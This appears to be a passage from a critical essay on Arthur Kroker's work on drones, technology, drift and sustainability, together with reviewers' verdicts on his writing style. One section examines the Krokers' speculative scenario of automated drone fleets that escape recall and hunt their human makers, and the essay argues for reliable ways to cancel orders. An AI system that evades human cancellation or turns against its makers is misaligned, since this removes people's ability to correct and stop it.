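Technology also plays a different role in the book. The 2011 essay never mentions drones and discusses technology mainly as communication, which Kroker thinks is inherently biased towards openness and participation and so works against undemocratic governments. In the book, technology lets a democratic government kill people from far away. Both claims could be true, since phone networks and drones are different technologies. But a theory of liberalism and technology ought to explain how the same state came to promote both, and moral certainty alone doesn't explain it.

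Even the idea of power turning back on itself, which is central to the book, has a more positive meaning in the essay. Kroker takes it from Nietzsche, who described a power that runs out of worthy enemies and becomes its own opponent. When he applies it to Obama's America, it mostly means restraint. By the time he spoke to Maravelis about his 2012 book, Kroker was praising the philosopher Judith Butler for showing what happens "when power turns into itself", citing drone warfare as one example.

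One piece of the essay's evidence for Obama's absolutism does not hold up. When Obama spoke in Cairo of "facts to be dealt with", he meant al-Qaeda's killing of nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001 and its declared intention to kill more. Kroker takes the phrase to mean that Obama's whole division of the world into friends and enemies is beyond debate, and then applies it to the remarks about evil in the Nobel lecture. But Obama had not denied that deciding who else counts as an enemy is a matter of judgement.

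### The fleet that nobody recalls

In their next piece on the subject, *Night Sky Drones* (2014), the Krokers imagine a time when nobody sends the drones any more. They start from the present, in which power has "taken to the air". Drones turn the sky into an eye, watching people, storing the pictures in distant archives and picking out targets. The Krokers think that this power controls space but is weak on time, because it cannot capture how people live through their days in a particular place. They had made a similar point in "Code Drift", where data could not keep up with the mind, but out-of-date data does more damage when it is used to choose targets.

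The Krokers then imagine a future in which empires have crumbled, the economy has collapsed, angry and dispossessed people fill the streets, and the rush for scarce resources has swept away borders. Fleets of fully automated drones, "long forgotten by their ground command", are still circling and hunting humans. The Krokers imagine a historian who wonders whether, when the drones came home, people had released a surveillance system under political supervision or a new species, "being drone", with "a score to settle against its human inventors".

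The abandoned fleet would be frightening even without a grudge. A landmine can kill a farmer decades after the army that laid it has gone home, and a drone with an old order and no one to cancel it would be a landmine that could fly and search. By adding a grudge, the Krokers replace a danger that engineers might create through neglect with one that nobody knows how to create. They also undercut the prediction in "After the Drones" that the machines will become more human. The fleet is so dangerous because it lacks a human ability, since even a very obedient soldier would eventually notice that his government had disappeared.

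The story also has a practical gap. Aircraft need fuel, spare parts and ammunition, which a collapsed society would not provide. The drones could keep hunting only if somebody had automated the airfields, and probably the factories, before the collapse.

The Krokers draw their own explanation from Greek myth, in which hubris is overreaching pride and nemesis is the punishment that follows. They say that the modern language of technology has left these myths out, and that drones may bring "mythic destiny" back. Hubris is a useful idea here because people who are proud of a machine may well be slow to look for its faults. Nemesis is less useful because many arrogant projects only lose money, and someone has to look at how the machines work to find out which ones could kill their makers.

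### Robots and artificial intelligence

The Krokers widened the subject to robots in *Technologies of the New Real* (2021). One chapter, "Dreaming with Drones", shares its title with the 2016 piece, and another is called "Robots Trekking Across the Uncanny Valley". The uncanny valley is the roboticist Masahiro Mori's name for the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. According to the publisher's description, synthetic biology is merging with artificial intelligence to form a "newly blended reality of machines, bodies, and affect", and the border between the human mind and simulated data has become ambivalent.

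Mori's uncanny valley describes how people react to robots. A robot with a rubber face and a slightly delayed smile can make someone uneasy without having any feelings itself. The idea therefore fits the modest version of Kroker's claim, that machines increasingly affect our emotions, but does not support the stronger one, that they will come to have emotions themselves.

Kroker fears that human traits such as resentment will pass into intelligent machines, and that their makers will repeat an old pattern of hubris without recognising it. He offers no technical account of how a machine would acquire a goal or choose a target, or why it would ignore an order to stop. This omission matters because the right response depends on the cause of the danger. Art that stirs the conscience is a reasonable response to pride, but if the trouble is an order that nobody can cancel, people need a reliable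 way to cancel it and probably a law that requires one.

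## How the book argues, and how reviewers judged it

Kroker doesn't explain how a drone could come to want anything, which is typical of his writing. He reads a striking device, artwork or news story as a sign of a change in the whole culture, and he seldom says how the two are connected. He treats the heart monitor, the Hogan twins and Bilal's camera this way in *Exits to the Posthuman Future*, and he had been writing like this for decades.

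Doughty (1999), in *The Interpretation of Technology*, retells one of the boldest examples. In a short piece from the 1990s, Kroker calls the launch of Windows 95 and the fall of Srebrenica, which happened within weeks of each other, "deeply entwined". Srebrenica was a Bosnian town that the United Nations had declared a safe haven, and Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Muslims there. Kroker thinks the world is splitting into people with a place in virtual life and "surplus flesh". He writes of the Muslims of Srebrenica, "They can be ethnically cleansed because they have first been technically cleansed."

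The pairing is memorable, and it is a fair criticism of people who queued at midnight for software and paid little attention to a massacre. But it doesn't explain the massacre, because the killers wanted territory without Muslims in it and didn't care who owned a computer. It doesn't explain the inattention either, since outsiders had ignored massacres long before there was software to distract them.

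Kroker combines theorists in much the same way. In his interview with Maravelis, he pairs each of the three feminist thinkers in his 2012 book with an older philosopher. He pairs Judith Butler with Nietzsche, Donna Haraway with Marx, and Katherine Hayles with Heidegger, since Hayles and Heidegger both saw dangers and possibilities in technology. He calls Haraway's "informatics of domination" a "brilliantly congealed expression of Marx's commodity fetishism". But Marx's term describes how, in a market, relations between people come to look like properties of the things they trade, while Haraway's describes networks of power that treat living bodies as information. A government could keep a file on everyone's DNA even in a country with no markets. Because Kroker combines the two ideas rather than comparing them, he doesn't have to decide which one explains that case.

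### McLuhan, sustainability and the earth's blanket

In chapter eleven, Kroker applies his method to a moral question. He credits McLuhan with a "tragic technological ethics", according to Landry, and adds a dark side to McLuhan's tetrad by looking for what each technology silences.

According to an endnote to Kroker's 2011 essay on the archive, every innovation extinguishes something, replaces something, keeps something in place through inertia, and causes accidents. Satellite navigation, for example, might extinguish the skill of reading a map, replace asking strangers for directions, keep people dependent on their cars, and occasionally direct a driver into a river. This list is more useful than most of what Kroker says about drift because it raises questions that researchers can test, such as whether drivers have become worse at reading maps.

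Three of the four ideas remain in the chapter's title as disappearance, substitution and inertia. The fourth was accidents in 2011, "abjection" in the interview with Maravelis and "abandonment" in the book. The choice of word affects whom we should blame, since nobody intends an accident but people often abandon things on purpose.

Kroker then examines the word "sustainability". He thinks overuse has made it a "floating signifier without fixed content", which speakers can fill with whatever meaning suits them. It can even come to mean its opposite when companies use it to maximise profit. He prefers "the Earth's blanket", an image from Indigenous peoples of the Pacific Northwest that he takes from the ethnobotanist Nancy Turner. He concludes that if "the earth is a blanket", then fracking, which forces fluid into underground rock to release oil or gas, is morally reprehensible, as are other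 violent new ways of extracting resources.

The blanket image doesn't show that fracking is wrong. A blanket keeps people warm, and so does gas from a fracked well. People also cut blankets up and wear them out, and nobody thinks this is wicked. The image does convey dependence well, because someone under a blanket on a cold night has reason to care about a tear anywhere in it, and that is a reason to be careful with the land. To condemn fracking in particular, Kroker would need facts about groundwater, leaking methane and earthquakes, or about whether the people who live there agreed to the drilling.

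Kroker also changes the image by making the earth itself the blanket. In Turner's phrase, the blanket is the layer of plants that covers the earth. On her version, clearing a forest is a more obvious wrong than fracturing rock a kilometre or more underground, although drilling sites need roads and cleared land too. Turner herself uses the word Kroker criticises in the subtitle of her 2005 book, *The Earth's Blanket: Traditional Teachings for Sustainable Living*.

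She was probably right to keep it. In fishing, "sustainable" clearly means that the fish can replace what is caught. Fracking fails that test because the gas took millions of years to form. Every other kind of mining fails it too, which suggests that the test is not a complete moral argument. But it is still a clearer objection to fracking than the blanket is, and a company that can misuse "sustainable" in its advertising could misuse a picture of a blanket just as easily.

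### Landry's verdict

Landry has a mixed opinion of the book. He considers its analyses of acceleration, drift, crash, Guardian Liberalism and McLuhan important. Most of his objections concern the writing. He compares Kroker to McLuhan, who also preferred the "oracular" exploration of possibilities to systematic argument. Landry grants that this approach makes sense for such a frenzied subject, but says it often makes it unclear what Kroker is arguing for.

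Landry also complains that Kroker often collapses different thinkers' concepts into the same thought. He thinks this is deliberate, part of an evocative style presumably meant to provoke a similar reaction in the reader, but he finds that it slips too easily into obscurity. He calls the style "an obstacle to be overcome", both for this reason and because he thinks Kroker does not ground his predictions about drones. He recommends the book to specialists in media theory who already know McLuhan, Foucault and Virilio well.

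That recommendation is awkward because the specialists who can supply the steps Kroker leaves out are also the readers most likely to be annoyed when he merges two thinkers who disagree. A newcomer might not notice, and could conclude that Virilio and McLuhan held the same view of electronic media, when Virilio feared much of what McLuhan sometimes welcomed.

Kroker uses a reported case, an artwork and a patent application in the same way, as signs of the times, so readers have little reason to ask which of them describe something that happened. Landry took Susan Dominus's magazine reporting for a short story, which may be a small example of this problem.

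### Kroker's case for speculative writing

Kroker had already defended this way of writing in the 2011 essay. He says there that nobody can think about the future of the archive within "the limits of traditional research narratives", partly because the larger patterns of technology are not yet fully visible. His main reason is that digital culture is "an uncertain borderland" where what has disappeared or been silenced often matters more than what people can search for and see. He therefore claims the right to write an essay that moves in the same uncanny way as its subject. He calls for a "speculative, imaginary thought" that would make the excluded parts of human life visible again.

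Anyone who writes about the future has to speculate, but speculation can still be definite. For example, a prediction that half of all households will own a certain device by 2030 can be checked in 2030.

Kroker's point about hidden things is stronger, since no search engine can find a letter that nobody kept, but researchers often investigate what is missing from records. To estimate how many people a census missed, statisticians run a second, independent survey and check whether the people in it also appear in the census. If one in twenty doesn't, the census probably missed about one person in twenty. Most enslaved people left no papers of their own, so historians of slavery work from ships' records and court testimony. Others can show when these researchers are wrong. This is especially important when the people being studied have been silenced, because they can't correct a writer who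 imagines them badly.

Kroker's defence may justify his style as a way to make readers notice things they had overlooked, but it does not make his claims easier to check. Doughty wondered whether Kroker's "giddy prose" was part of the euphoria about technology that Kroker condemns, or whether it accurately mimicked the noise around us. Even if it was mimicry, a writer can describe a bewildering subject clearly.

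### Endorsements and other readers

Some of the book's admirers like what Landry objects to. The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling also calls it "oracular", but as a compliment, and says that the ghosts of Nietzsche and McLuhan should read every page aloud. He considers it Kroker's "most humane, personal, and deeply felt work". Hayles calls the book an "exciting and crucially important synthesis of recent trends". John Armitage of the University of Southampton calls it a "tour de force" and Kroker a founder of the study of posthuman futures.

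The publisher printed all three comments as endorsements alongside its description of Kroker's book, so they are advertising, not independent reviews. Hayles was also one of the three thinkers Kroker's previous book was about. The praise may still be sincere, but a publisher has no reason to print a doubtful endorsement.

Independent reviews of the book are scarce. The bookseller IberLibro quotes a favourable one from the journal *Cultural Politics*, which Armitage helped to found, but does not name the reviewer. The reviewer finds the analysis complex and profound, free of both nostalgia and "unbridled optimism", and praises Kroker for drawing attention to the "essentially elusive character" of the future. Landry finds the argument itself elusive, and a reader can accept that the future is elusive and still want to know what Kroker is claiming about it.

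Kroker's idea of drift seems to have had little influence on later scholarship. Researchers were already measuring random copying in baby names and pottery before the Krokers wrote about code drift, and they took their models from genetics. The clearest responses to Kroker's idea come from a blog and an artist.

The blog post *the posthuman and the information guerrilla* (syntheticzero, 2014) shares the blogger Edmund's response to another blogger, Steve Hickman. Edmund connects Kroker's "drift culture" to the *dérive*, or drift, of the Situationists, a group of radical artists and theorists in postwar Europe who made unplanned journeys through cities, guided by the atmosphere of the streets. This connection changes the idea a good deal, because people choose to go on a *dérive*, whereas nobody chooses which gene variants become common by chance.

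A commenter on syntheticzero is amazed that so many people find randomness a reason for optimism. The commenter argues that noise is a normal part of how markets, brains and evolution work, and that much of the investment in information technology goes into extracting signals from the noise people make. The commenter also rejects the romantic idea that human creativity is too special for systems of control to absorb. Far-right websites, for example, regularly cite the left's inventive concepts and jargon as proof of intellectual decay.

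This is a serious problem for the Krokers' hope, in "Code Drift", that people will resist control by using networks in ways nobody planned. When a commuter takes an unusual route, a company that tracks her phone may learn more about her than it would on an ordinary day. Unplanned acts can be resistance, but being unplanned is not enough to make them so.

The artist Marc Garrett (2015), a co-founder of the arts organisation Furtherfield, discusses Kroker's 2012 book *Body Drift* in a review of the same name. In the book, drift means that each of us occupies many bodies at once, including gendered, disciplined, labouring and technologically augmented ones. Garrett thinks the book had become even more relevant in the three years since it came out, and that Kroker captures the fluidity of networked life well. He does not criticise the style.

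That may be because Garrett already knew the thinkers Kroker discusses, who he says deeply influenced his own work. His reaction fits Landry's view that Kroker best suits readers who are already prepared. An artist can also make good use of a suggestive idea without checking whether it is true.

### Reviews of Kroker's earlier books

Critics have long complained that Kroker's writing is obscure. Doughty mentions "unparsable prose" and "fuzzball concepts", although he came to think there was more to Kroker than these. He agrees with the philosopher Mark Kingwell that many of Kroker's fans enjoy the books without really understanding them. Doughty likes the books too, considers Kroker's message "deeply humane", and finds an urgent sense of loss beneath the jargon.

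Two reviewers of *The Possessed Individual*, Kroker's 1992 book on French theories of technology, did not make Landry's other complaint, that Kroker merges different thinkers. Lovink admired the book's clear images and said that Kroker dealt with the French authors "in their own right", without criticising them or setting them against one another. Cragg, in a review also titled *The Possessed Individual*, praised Kroker's frequent comments on where the theorists agree and disagree. Both reviewers could be right, since Kroker could describe the disagreements without taking sides.

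Cragg wanted more examples from popular culture, especially from communication technology, to show how far technology had taken hold of everyday life. Kroker's later work has many such examples, including iPhone apps, Facebook and YouTube.

In his 1992 book, Kroker gave each theorist or pair of theorists a separate subject, such as speed for Virilio and simulation for Jean Baudrillard, which made them hard to confuse. He arranged *Exits to the Posthuman Future* by theme instead, and named only McLuhan in a chapter title. When he uses several theorists in a chapter to support the same point, their disagreements make that point harder to argue.
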